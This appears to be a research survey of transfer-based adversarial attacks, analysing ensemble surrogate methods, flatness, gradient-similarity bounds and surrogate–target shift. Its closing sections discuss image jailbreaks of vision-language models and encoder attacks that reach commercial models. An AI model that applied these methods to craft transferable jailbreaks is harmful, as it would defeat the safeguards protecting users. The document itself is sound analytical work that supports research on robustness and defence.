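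### Are ensembles' examples flatter?

With several surrogates, flatness can refer to the average loss or to each model's own loss, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose one surrogate's loss is 5 + x and another's is 5 − x, where x is the change to a single pixel. Their average is 5 for every x, so it is perfectly flat. Yet a change of 1 in either direction lowers one model's loss to 4 and raises the other's to 6.

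The surrogates' gradients are nearly orthogonal, so the average loss of four surrogates is only about half as steep as each model's own loss. When flatness is measured on the average loss, an ensemble attack could therefore appear to find flatter examples only because the gradients partly cancel.

The same distinction applies to RAP. An attacker can use one reverse perturbation for the whole ensemble, chosen to lower the average loss as much as possible, or a separate one for each surrogate. The separate version is stricter because each perturbation can be chosen to lower its own model's loss as much as possible. In the example above, the lowest average loss within a distance of 1 is 5 with a shared perturbation and 4 with separate ones.

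In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng and colleagues use the separate version in an attack called DRAP, which they present as a correction of RAP. Their ablations compare this version with flatness computed for the ensemble as a whole. They conclude that seeking flatness and diversifying the surrogates both help transfer, and report that DRAP outperforms 23 other attacks. But their theoretical bound contains the sharpness of the average loss, so it does not by itself favour separate perturbations.

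Zhang and colleagues also tested AFA with two surrogates. For each of the six possible pairs from Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, they averaged the two networks' logits and attacked the two remaining networks and three adversarially trained ones. AFA had the highest success rates for every pair, so its advantage persists with a second surrogate, although they present these results only as a chart. The experiment does not show whether two surrogates lead to flatter examples than one, because they did not measure flatness in either case.

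Some indirect evidence suggests that flatness and ensembles help in partly separate ways. When Chen and colleagues added the flatness part of their attack to a plain attack on six surrogates, the success rate on ordinary models still rose. So the plain attack evidently hadn't provided all the benefit of searching for flatness, though it may have provided some.

None of the experiments described here measures flatness as the number of surrogates grows, so they don't test the claim that ensembles work by producing flatter examples. To test it, a researcher could build examples with one, two, four and eight surrogates, then measure the largest drop in loss within a fixed distance on models not used in the attack. Using separate models would avoid the artificial flatness that comes from averaging the surrogates' losses. The examples compared would also need similar losses, since an example with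 low loss can be flat without fooling the model. If transfer success still rose with the number of surrogates among equally flat examples, flatness could not explain that gain.

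## Should the surrogates resemble each other or differ?

Researchers give conflicting advice on which surrogates to choose and how to combine their gradients. SVRE (2022) and AdaEA (2023), both ensemble attacks, are designed to reduce the differences between the surrogates' gradients. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* that those differences help transfer and that an attack should not reduce them. Yao and colleagues also recommend diversity. Some of the conflict arises because papers use "diversity" to mean different things.

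### What diversity means

When Yao and colleagues say that surrogates differ, they mean that the models' outputs vary on the same adversarial example (prediction variance). Other researchers mean that the same small change to an image affects the models differently (low gradient similarity). A third meaning is statistical independence, which depends on how the attacker obtained the models rather than on how they behave.

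Suppose an image has two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1. If one model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂, both give 1, so their prediction variance is zero, but their gradients are orthogonal. If the second model instead outputs x₁ + 3, the models give 1 and 4, but their gradients are identical. Neither comparison shows whether the models are statistically dependent.

Yao and colleagues expect models with very different outputs to have different gradients too, but leave the link to future research. The second pair of models shows that very different outputs don't always come with different gradients.

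In papers on attacks, difference between surrogates often has yet another meaning, which is how much the attack's steps vary from one surrogate to the next. SVRE, AdaEA and the attack by Tang and colleagues all leave the surrogates unchanged and differ only in how they use the gradients. An attacker could therefore choose very different surrogates and still look for a perturbation on which their gradients agree.

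### Gradient similarity and smoothness

*TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021, not the Yang group that tested up to 20 surrogates) proves limits on how often an attack transfers from one model to another. The limits depend on S, the cosine between the models' loss gradients, and on how smooth the models are. The paper measures smoothness with a number β, where moving the input by a distance d changes a model's gradient by at most βd. A smaller β means a smoother model.

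For a targeted attack with a step of length ε, the argument for the lower limit runs as follows:

1. The attack succeeds on the surrogate, so its step goes some distance in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss on the chosen label. Smoothness limits the error in treating the loss as a straight line.
2. Two directions with a cosine of S differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2S). The step therefore goes almost as far in the target's direction, with a shortfall of at most ε√(2 − 2S).
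3. If that is still as far as the target requires, the attack transfers. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns this into a probability.

The full bound also subtracts terms for the models' ordinary errors, the attack's failures on the surrogate, and curvature. In the best case these terms vanish, the step follows the surrogate's gradient exactly, and a tiny perturbation is enough to fool the target. The guaranteed transfer rate is then 1 − √(2 − 2S), which is 55% for a cosine of 0.9, 37% for 0.8, and zero for 0.5 or less. Cosines between ImageNet classifiers are around 0.02, so the bound guarantees no transfer between them. The bound's condition is even harder to meet in practice because S is the lowest cosine over all inputs and labels.

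The upper limit rests on the fact that one step cannot closely follow two gradients that point apart. The best compromise lies halfway between them and has a cosine of √((1 + S)/2) with each, or 0.71 if they are orthogonal. At least one model's loss on the chosen label therefore falls more slowly than it would in an attack on that model alone. The transfer rate is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − εB[1 + √((1 + S)/2)] − βε²),

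as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on ordinary images, ℓ is the lowest loss on the chosen label before the attack, B is the largest gradient length, and S is now the highest cosine.

Suppose both average losses are 0.1, ℓ is 8, εB is 3 and βε² is 0.5. The limit is 13% if the gradients can be identical and 8% if they are always orthogonal. With less smooth models, for which βε² is 1.5, the limits rise to 40% and 15%. The proof doesn't assume that the target is unknown to the attacker, so the limit also applies to an ensemble attack on both models.

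Smoothness raises the guaranteed transfer rate for models with similar gradients and lowers the maximum rate for models with dissimilar ones, so smoothness alone does not make transfer more or less likely. Both bounds suggest that more gradient similarity improves transfer, although Yao and colleagues describe this work as suggesting that *less* similarity does.

Yang and colleagues also prove that two accurate models seldom disagree on adversarial examples if those examples are distributed much like ordinary images. If each model errs on at most 5% of ordinary images, their disagreement rate on adversarial examples is at most 10% plus the distance between the two distributions. This limit is almost no use for strong attacks, however. If an attack fools one of these models on 90% of images without changing what the images show, the distance must be at least 85%, which raises the limit to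 at least 95%.

### Training models not to share weaknesses

Yang and colleagues turned the bounds into a defence, also called TRS, which trains several models to predict together. It adds two penalties to the training loss. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between each pair of models' gradients. They use the absolute value because they want orthogonal gradients, and minimising the cosine itself would favour gradients that point in opposite directions. The second is the length of the gradients at the point near each training image where they are longest, which makes the models smoother throughout the area around the image.

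For each of several training methods, they trained three models, attacked each model directly, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other two. The table gives the average transfer rate over the six pairings. The 2019 diversity training described earlier penalises similar gradients but not a lack of smoothness. DVERGE trains each model against fragile features that the others use.

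| Training | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6 | 98.1 |
| Diversity training of 2019 | 84.5 | 78.2 |
| TRS | 29.7 | 23.2 |
| DVERGE | 16.8 | 14.2 |

Direct attacks still fooled every model on at least 99% of images, so transfer did not drop simply because the models were harder to fool. The small gain from the 2019 method supports the claim that dissimilar gradients are not enough. But DVERGE has the lowest transfer even though it penalises neither gradient similarity nor roughness, so those penalties are not the only way to give models different weaknesses.

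Yang and colleagues also tested TRS without its smoothness penalty. Under a 50-step attack with small perturbations, removing the penalty cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.5% to zero. Penalizing gradient length only at the training images gave 15.7%. The attackers had full access to the ensemble, however, so the test measures overall robustness, not transfer between its members.

### Smoother surrogates can resemble the target less

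The bounds imply that an attacker should choose a smooth surrogate whose gradients resemble the target's. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) argues that training often improves one of these properties at the expense of the other. The title refers to the finding that models adversarially trained with small perturbations make better surrogates than ordinary models, while stronger adversarial training makes them worse. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but also changes the data it learns from, which pulls its gradients away from those of ordinary targets. When the training is mild, the added smoothness helps transfer more than the change in gradients hurts it.

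The paper extends the argument to other training methods that alter the data. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The table shows how often untargeted attacks succeed when made on surrogates trained in these ways, averaged over the target models ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121.

| Surrogate's training | Budget 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
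|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2 | 81.1 | 93.8 |
| Mild mixup | 36.1 | 59.9 | 80.5 |
| Strong mixup | 19.1 | 33.5 | 54.1 |
| Mild CutMix | 29.7 | 48.1 | 67.1 |
| Strong CutMix | 13.1 | 19.1 | 30.4 |

Both methods are popular because they help classifiers generalise to new images, but they make surrogates far worse. Altering the training data does not always do this much harm. At the smallest budget, mild cutout, which blanks out part of each image, lowers success only from 54.3% to 51.5% on ResNet-50 and from 42.3% to 41.3% on VGG-16. Success rates alone cannot show whether similarity or smoothness changed, but they do show that varying the training method just to make an ensemble more diverse is risky, because the added surrogates may differ by being less like the target.

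### Resembling each other or resembling the target

With several surrogates, resemblance to one another and resemblance to the target can have opposite effects. The earlier illustration can separate the two. It gave every model's gradient a shared part of squared length a and a noise part of squared length b, and assumed that different models' noise was independent. Now let the noise of any two surrogates have a cosine of ρ. The squared length of the sum of N noise vectors then has N terms of size 1 and N(N − 1) terms of size ρ. Dividing by N² and multiplying by b leaves averaged noise of squared length

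b(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If the target's noise is unrelated to the surrogates', the cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's gradient is

a / √(a + b(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)).

The table uses a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

| Noise correlation ρ | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

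Averaging cannot remove the noise that surrogates share with each other but not with the target. If the noise in any two surrogates has a correlation of 0.25, an unlimited number of them does no better than four with independent noise.

The surrogates' gradients are similar partly because of the useful shared part and partly because of this common noise, and an attacker who measures only the surrogates cannot tell how much each contributes. At ρ = 0.5, any two surrogates have a cosine of a + bρ = 0.55, but each has a cosine of only 0.10 with the target.

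Noise that the surrogates share is useful if the target shares it too. Suppose the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between models in the same family and 0 between models in different families. The table gives the cosine between the surrogates' averaged gradient and the target's gradient.

| Four surrogates | Target from family A | Target from family B | Target from a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
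| All from A | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Two from A, two from B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| One each from A, B, C and D | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

An attacker who knows the target's model family should choose surrogates from that family, even though they resemble each other. For an attacker who doesn't know the family, a varied ensemble reduces the risk of choosing only surrogates unlike the target, but it succeeds somewhat less often against targets that a narrower ensemble would have matched.

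It is unclear how correlated the noise of real surrogates is. In Chen and colleagues' tests of the common-weakness attack, the average cosine was probably about 0.02 both among the surrogates and between surrogates and targets. If so, the surrogates' noise was almost uncorrelated on average, though a few pairs could still be closely related. Even a weak correlation matters when the shared part is this small. With a = 0.02 and 16 surrogates, a noise correlation of 0.05 lowers the cosine with a new model from 0.07 to 0.06.

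### How the competing attacks use gradients

SVRE starts each round by computing the surrogates' average gradient. It then uses one surrogate at a time, correcting that surrogate's gradient before taking a step. Suppose that at the start of the round the average is (2, 1) and surrogate A's gradient is (5, 1). A few steps later, A's gradient is (5.5, 1.5). SVRE subtracts A's starting gradient and adds the average, which gives (2.5, 1.5). This replaces A's starting gradient with the average while keeping the change in A's gradient since then. AdaEA adjusts how much weight each surrogate gets and filters the combined gradient to reduce disagreement.

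Tang and colleagues' attack, SMER, also visits one surrogate at a time, but uses each gradient without such a correction. With four surrogates, each round makes 16 visits in random order. SMER scales every gradient to a standard length, adds it to a running total and steps in the direction of that total. It also adjusts a weight for each surrogate, using a simple form of reinforcement learning that rewards a high loss on the whole ensemble.

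Tang and colleagues see SMER's visits to one surrogate after another as a way to exploit diversity. Chen and colleagues' common-weakness attack visits the surrogates in a very similar way, but to align their gradients. Their derivation applies only loosely to SMER, which uses the sign of each gradient entry, but SMER's success may still be partly due to agreement between the surrogates.

Tang and colleagues measured "discrepancy" by comparing each attack's direction with the surrogates' average gradient. SMER's direction moved furthest from the average. SVRE's and AdaEA's also moved away from it as the attack went on, although they aim to avoid this. The measure describes the attack's path and does not show how much the surrogates differ.

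### What the comparisons show

The next table compares the attacks with plain averaging, all with MI-FGSM as the base attack. The figures are average success rates in percent on models that were not surrogates. The results for three surrogates come from Yao and colleagues, and those for four transformers from Cao and colleagues. The results for the mixed ensemble with a budget of 8/255 come from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, and those for the other two ensembles from Tang and colleagues.

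| Surrogates | Targets | Plain | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional, one transformer | 2 convolutional | 71.4 | 72.1 | – | – |
| Two convolutional, one transformer | 3 transformers | 52.6 | 48.6 | – | – |
| Two of each, 16/255 | 5 convolutional | 81.8 | 85.4 | 82.4 | 90.8 |
| Two of each, 16/255 | 6 transformers | 78.5 | 74.8 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Two of each, 8/255 | 8 convolutional | 46.3 | 51.5 | 50.9 | 54.3 |
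| Two of each, 8/255 | 9 transformers | 39.3 | 37.1 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| Four convolutional | 3 robust transformers | 52.9 | 60.4 | 52.0 | 64.6 |
| Four transformers | 7 convolutional | 57.9 | 80.9 | 69.8 | 81.0 |
| Four transformers | 7 transformers | 72.3 | 97.4 | 92.2 | 97.4 |

(The averages come from the results for individual targets. One published average for AdaEA, 47.6%, does not match those results, which average 50.9%. Cao and colleagues also list an eighth mostly convolutional target, but its figures equal the mean of the other seven, so the table omits it.)

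In Yao and colleagues' test, SVRE does worse than plain averaging on four of the five unseen targets, with the largest gap on ViT (32.4% against 37.3%). It does slightly better on two of its own surrogates and equally well on the third. This looks like overfitting to the surrogates. Plain averaging also does better on the same four targets after the surrogates are fine-tuned.

SVRE trails plain averaging on transformers in all three tests with mixed surrogates, though it leads on convolutional networks. It leads everywhere when the surrogates come from one family. Reducing the variation between steps may therefore do more harm when the surrogates differ greatly, as Tang and colleagues argue. But the result on transformers depends on the base attack. When the attack also resizes the image at random, SVRE beats plain averaging on the nine transformers by 55.8% to 50.0% with the same mixed surrogates.

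SMER never does worse than SVRE here, which seems to favour diversity. However, the two perform equally well when all the surrogates are transformers, even though they treat differences between gradients in opposite ways. Both take many small steps per round, each based on one surrogate.

In Tang and colleagues' results, SMER's lead over AdaEA was not consistently largest with mixed ensembles, as it should have been if SMER worked by exploiting differences between surrogates. With two convolutional surrogates and two transformers, SMER led by 11.6 points on convolutional targets and 11.8 on transformers. Its leads on those targets were 12.5 and 8.7 points, respectively, with four convolutional surrogates, and 18.1 and 10.3 with four transformers.

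Tang and colleagues also report targeted attacks on three adversarially trained networks, using four convolutional surrogates. With a base attack that shifts and resizes the image, SMER succeeded on 27.3% of images, SVRE on 5.1%, AdaEA on 2.6% and plain averaging on 2.3%. They take these results as a sign that reducing diversity is incompatible with targeted attacks. But SVRE and AdaEA, the two attacks that reduce diversity, did at least as well as plain averaging, so the reduction did no visible harm.

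In Cao and colleagues' measurements, SVRE also takes about nine times as long as plain averaging, and SMER about 19 times. None of these comparisons gives plain averaging the same amount of computation.

### Two attacks from 2025

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* tries to get the benefits of both approaches. Its attack, NAMEA, is based on the observation that convolutional networks and transformers rely on different parts of an image. Covering the regions that matter most to a ResNet-18 lowered other convolutional networks' accuracy by up to 30%, but lowered transformers' accuracy by less than 10%. NAMEA therefore computes two gradients each time it visits a surrogate. It computes the first from the whole image, and the second after replacing the regions that matter most to that surrogate with noise, so that the second gradient has to come from the rest of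 the image. It then merges the two gradients.

With the mixed surrogates and a budget of 8/255, NAMEA fools the convolutional targets 63.2% of the time and the transformers 58.7%, about nine and ten points more than SMER. Average success falls by 9.2 points without the gradient from the less important regions, and by 7.4 without the other gradient. Using both doubles the number of gradients per visit. To check whether this explains the gain, the researchers gave SMER randomly transformed copies of the image, so it also worked with two versions at each visit. NAMEA still did better. The gain therefore seems to come partly from which image regions the attack uses, and it fits the idea that an ensemble can cover separate weaknesses as well as find shared ones.

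Cao and colleagues' ViT-EnsembleAttack changes the surrogates themselves by making three randomised variants of each transformer. One drops some attention heads (the parts that relate patches of the image to each other), another rescales the attention scores, and the third mixes up internal features. The method searches on separate images for the amount of randomness that makes attacks on a variant transfer best to the other surrogates, rather than the amount that makes the variants differ most.

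The attack also gives more weight to surrogates with a low loss and triples the step size, two changes that have little to do with diversity. Cao and colleagues introduced them because the plain ensemble attack had not converged and fooled some of its own surrogates less than 80% of the time. Their ablation averages the results over four base attacks.

| Changes to the plain ensemble attack | Transformers (%) | Mostly convolutional (%) |
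|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| Larger steps | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| Larger steps and reweighting | 89.2 | 66.9 |
| Randomised variants | 93.4 | 78.8 |
| All three | 98.4 | 88.3 |

Larger steps alone add about 17 points to plain averaging on each group of targets. Over the same four base attacks, AdaEA averages 85.1% on the first group and 52.5% on the second, while SVRE averages 93.0% and 69.5%. Plain averaging with larger steps beats AdaEA and comes within about six points of SVRE. Much of the apparent benefit of reducing gradient differences in this test may come from comparing against an attack that stopped too early.

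Once the other two changes are in place, the randomised variants add nine points on transformers and 21 on the mostly convolutional targets. This is better evidence for varied surrogates than the comparison between SMER and SVRE, because the ablation changes the models and keeps the rest of the attack the same. But the variants also raise the number of gradients per round from four to 24, and Cao and colleagues chose the randomness for its effect on transfer, so the ablation cannot separate the benefit of variety from that of extra gradients and better-chosen surrogates.

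## What happens when the target is unlike every surrogate?

An attacker who has only convolutional networks may need to fool a transformer. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a ViT target. Both are trained on the same dataset, but their architectures and training methods differ so much that treating them as draws from one distribution of models is misleading. The gap between the surrogates' distribution and the target's is called the surrogate–target shift, and most of the theory above assumes there is none.

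### What extra surrogates cannot fix

Suppose an attacker can choose between two adversarial examples.

| Example | Convolutional networks fooled | Transformers fooled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 80% |

An attacker with a few convolutional surrogates will probably choose A, and one with thousands almost certainly will, because the empirical risk approaches the population risk over convolutional networks only. A's success rate against transformers remains 50%. With equal numbers of both kinds of surrogate, A would average 70% and B 80%, so the attacker would choose B.

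The other explanations need similar corrections. In the simple model of optima scattered around a common centre, suppose the target's optimum is instead scattered around a different centre, offset by Δ in each dimension. The expected squared distance from the adversarial example to the target's optimum then becomes σ²(1 + 1/n) + Δ² per dimension. Adding surrogates reduces the σ²/n term but does not change Δ².

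In the geometric illustration, every model's gradient has a shared part of squared length a. If the part of the target's gradient along the surrogates' shared direction has a smaller squared length a′, the cosine between the averaged gradient and the target's gradient becomes √(a × a′) / √(a + b/N). The table uses Δ² = 3σ², a = 0.1 and a′ = 0.01.

| Surrogates | Squared distance, no shift | Squared distance, shift | Cosine, no shift | Cosine, shift |
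|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2σ² | 5σ² | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.25σ² | 4.25σ² | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| No limit | σ² | 4σ² | 0.32 | 0.10 |

In the first model, an unlimited ensemble now reduces the squared distance by 20% instead of 50%. In the second, it still roughly triples the cosine, but from a much lower starting value, and it doesn't help at all if a′ is zero.

The shift does not affect the split into vulnerability and diversity, which holds for any distribution of models.

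### A bound with a term for the shift

Zheng and colleagues measure how often an attack fails, so a lower risk is better for the attacker, the reverse of the convention used so far. Let F_S(z) be the share of models in the surrogates' distribution that an example z fails to fool, and F_T(z) the same share for the targets' distribution. For any example x′,

F_T(x′) = F_S(x′) + [F_T(x′) − F_S(x′)].

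The term in brackets is how much less effective the shift makes the attack. To bound it, they define a discrepancy D. In its simplest version, D is the largest absolute difference between F_T(z) and F_S(z) over all inputs z within the perturbation budget for which F_S(z) is at most a threshold r. The threshold restricts the comparison to inputs that already work on the surrogates.

With high probability, the bound is then

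F_T(x′) ≤ failure rate on the K surrogates + sharpness + D + confidence term.

Sharpness is the largest rise in the surrogates' average failure rate within a distance ρ of x′. The confidence term shrinks as K grows.

Adding surrogates from the same family doesn't change D, because D compares averages over whole distributions and doesn't depend on K. In the example above, where the targets are transformers and the surrogates are convolutional networks, A fails on 50% of the targets and 10% of the surrogates. D is therefore 0.4 whether the attacker has four convolutional networks or 4,000. When half the surrogates are transformers, A's failure rate on the surrogates rises to 30% and the difference falls to 0.2. If r is 0.25, A then no longer counts, and D falls to zero because B fails equally often on both kinds of model.

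The mix helps because it leads the attacker to B. It doesn't make A any better, since 0.3 + 0.2 equals 0.1 + 0.4.

This version of the bound gives little information about the size of the shift, because the step that introduces D is true by definition. The difference at one input can never exceed the largest difference over a set that contains it. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee contains a similar term, borrowed from research on models that must work on unfamiliar kinds of data.

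The confidence term is also too large to be useful. For the images' 268,203 pixel values, and with ρ equal to the largest perturbation the formula allows for, the term is about 15 with 200 surrogates. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, and the term drops below 1 only at about 47,000 surrogates.

The sharpness term has a narrower role than the paper's discussion suggests. It helps bound the failure rate over the surrogates' distribution when the attacker has only a sample from that distribution. Zheng and colleagues also argue that a flat example should survive small differences between the surrogates' loss and the target's. That is plausible, but the bound does not make D smaller for flatter examples.

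### Does the bound favour diverse surrogates?

Zheng and colleagues also derive versions of D from other measures of the distance between distributions. One, based on the χ² divergence, divides the squared difference in failure rates by the variance of the surrogates' losses on the same input. A larger variance makes this D smaller, so they conclude that surrogates should vary in their weaknesses, both between families and within each family.

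However, that version of the bound contains a second term that grows with the variance. For a single input where the failure rates differ by g and the surrogates' losses have variance V, the cost of the shift is at most

g²/(cV) + cV/4,

where c is any positive number. The best choice is c = 2g/V, which makes each term g/2. The total is g, whatever the variance. If g = 0.3, for example, doubling V from 0.09 to 0.18 leaves the total at 0.3. Greater variance therefore doesn't tighten the bound by itself. It helps only if the more varied surrogates also bring the average failure rates closer together, or lead the attack to a better example.

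### Removing one kind of surrogate at a time

The experiments give better support for varied surrogates. Zheng and colleagues took five networks from four groups: ordinary convolutional networks, ordinary transformers, and adversarially trained versions of both. They trained each network for 40 more passes over the data and saved a copy after every pass, giving 200 surrogates. They then removed one group from the surrogates and attacked targets of that kind, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

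| Group removed | Success on matching targets with all groups (%) | After removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 80.3 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary transformers | 42.6 | 35.2 |
| Adversarially trained convolutional | 24.9 | 23.7 |
| Adversarially trained transformers | 20.2 | 16.6 |

Removing half of a group's surrogates had no significant effect, and the attack still did much better with three quarters of them removed than with the whole group removed. This fits the idea that including a group matters more than how many surrogates it contains.

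The sizes of the drops are harder to compare, because the ordinary convolutional group supplied two of the five networks, or 80 of the 200 surrogates, while each of the other groups supplied 40. Success rates on the adversarially trained targets also had little room to fall, since even the weakest attack in the paper's main comparison scores 14.6% on the convolutional targets and 11.9% on the transformers.

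When the training method was held fixed, removing one architecture usually weakened transfer to the other. Removing ordinary models barely affected transfer to adversarially trained ones, and removing adversarially trained models barely affected transfer to ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise attackers with few surrogates to mix training methods first and architectures second, which fits Chen and colleagues' results with the common-weakness attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also reports that, on average, undefended surrogates work better against undefended targets and defended surrogates work better against defended ones. However, two of its attacks, BIA and SSAH, did better against a defended ImageNet model with an undefended surrogate.

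One surrogate can sometimes represent two architectures. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers. Using it as the only ordinary surrogate worked about as well as using separate convolutional networks and transformers.

The paper's overall comparison with other attacks is less informative about the shift. Zheng and colleagues' attack averages 46.2% over 31 targets, ahead of SIA at 45.1%, but it uses 200 surrogates and SIA uses five. SIA also does better on both groups of ordinary targets. Removing the flatness part of Zheng and colleagues' attack weakens it by only two or three points, far less than removing the ordinary convolutional networks does.

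Even a surrogate trained in the same way as the target may produce weaker attacks than direct access to the target. *TransferBreaker* (2026) presents a defence for speech-recognition models. In one test, the attacker trained a surrogate on the target's private data by the same procedure, changing only the random seed. Attacks made on this surrogate worked better against the target than attacks made on the public base model, but worse than attacks made with direct access to the target. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the different paths that training took. The surrogate and target come from the same distribution of models, so attacking several such surrogates might reduce the gap. The gap may be smaller for ordinary models, because this defence is designed to prevent transfer.

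### Can the attacker measure the shift?

Computing D requires the average loss over the targets, which the attacker does not have. Zheng and colleagues call the terms that involve the targets intractable and use them only as a guide to choosing surrogates.

An attacker cannot tell from the surrogates alone whether an attack will transfer to a target unlike all of them. In Tramèr and colleagues' altered digit task, attacks made on linear models did not transfer to a quadratic model. An attacker with only linear models would have the same surrogates whether the target was linear or quadratic.

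A partial substitute is to leave out each family in turn, build examples on the others, and measure how much success falls on the missing family. In the removal experiment, the drop ranges from 1 to 33 points, so the result for one family is a poor guide to the result for another. The experiment also does not test a target unlike all of the families.

An attacker who can submit images to the target no longer needs D. Testing the attack on 100 randomly chosen images gives its success rate to within about 14 percentage points, with 95% confidence. D would still be hard to measure, because it is a maximum over every input that fools enough surrogates, and any finite search could miss the worst input.

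### When ensembles of eight models did not transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image "jailbreaks" transfer among more than 40 vision-language models, which accept images and text and answer in text. A jailbreak makes a model give helpful answers to harmful requests. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

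| Surrogates | Target | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One model (30 tried) | Any other model | Little or none |
| Eight models (three ensembles tried) | Any model outside the ensemble | Little or none |
| One model | Same starting weights, extra training data | Partial: score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| One model after one pass over the data | The same model after three passes | Slight: score rose from about 30% to 40% |
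| Eight highly similar models | A ninth similar model | Strong, close to the maximum |
| Eight highly similar models | The same design, trained in two stages | None |

The images always worked on the surrogates, scoring about 87.5% in the two tests of partial transfer. Transfer did not improve when the target shared a vision encoder (the part that processes the picture) or a language model with the surrogate. Among the highly similar models, transfer improved as the number of surrogates rose from one to two to eight, except when the target was the model trained in two stages.

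That last failure is a clear case of surrogate–target shift, since none of the eight surrogates had been through two-stage training. Shift is a less obvious explanation for the failure of the three mixed ensembles, because most of the models came from a single collection called Prismatic. The models in that collection may differ so much from one another that eight are too few.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that fooling eight models was no harder than fooling one, and they suggest that an image has too many adjustable values for eight models to constrain it. But image size cannot be the whole explanation, since ImageNet images also have many adjustable values and four surrogates already help with those. The researchers stress that they do not rule out transferable image jailbreaks, and that other attacks might have succeeded.

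### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares two authors with this one, offers an explanation. It distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

Suppose a network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second network applies the same rotation to both φ(x) and w. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input harms both equally. But a change δ added directly to the representation can affect them differently. If w = (1, 0), adding δ = (1, 0) raises the first network's output by 1. If the rotation is 90 degrees, the second network's weights are at right angles to δ, so adding δ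 doesn't change its output.

With a random rotation, the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The average size of the effect is about √(2/(πH)) times the harm to the first network, where H is the length of the representation. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2% of the harm to the first. Attacking more networks would not help if each had its own random rotation, because the next network's rotation would be unrelated to all of them. This case corresponds to a shared part of zero in the geometric illustration.

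Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the image transferred with little or no loss of success, while changes to the representations hardly transferred, apart from occasional partial success at the first layer. The number of surrogates (one, three, five or seven) made no apparent difference. Ensembles usually help changes to the image transfer, but here the changes already transferred well from a single surrogate. The budgets were also large, with the smallest four times the usual 16/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

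Representation attacks did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 language model, each fine-tuned slightly differently. The average cosine between any two versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), separated the two cases less well because it was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA compares which inputs two models treat as similar and ignores rotations, so it cannot detect the mismatch that the proof describes.

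In the vision-language models of the 2024 study, a projector converts the vision encoder's output into a form that the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image therefore acts on the language model like a change to its representation. They found that no two models had similar representations of images just after the projector. When they bypassed the projector and changed the representation directly, the attacks did transfer, which suggests that the projector is the obstacle. Text attacks, which do not pass through the projector, also transferred, though success on individual targets ranged from 0% to 100%. The failure with two-stage training fits this account, because that procedure first trains the projector without the language model.

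The proof does not quite cover this case, though. An image is still an input to the whole system, so if two vision-language models computed the same function, an image attack would work equally well on both. The explanation therefore requires the models to respond differently to unusual images. It is also based on models with a separate projector and may not apply to models that process images and text together from the start.

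### Encoder attacks that reach commercial models

Other image attacks do transfer to commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three versions of CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned pictures, as surrogates. They altered images so that a model would respond as if it saw a different, chosen picture. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Two earlier methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same surrogates, so success depends heavily on the attack method as well as on the models.

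Success rates can also differ sharply between targets. In one set of results, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports 85% on GPT-4o, 76% on Gemini 2.0 and 17% on Claude 3.5.

The number of surrogates cannot explain the contrast with Schaeffer and colleagues' study, where attacks built on eight surrogates failed to transfer. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports success against GPT-4o with a single CLIP model.

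The attacker's goal is a more likely explanation. To change a model's description of an image, an attack has to make the vision encoder represent the wrong content. Encoders trained on pictures and captions should largely represent the same content, and the rest of the system is trained to describe what the encoder represents. A jailbreak, by contrast, has to make the projector and the language model behave in a way that their training was not meant to produce, and this may depend much more on the individual model.

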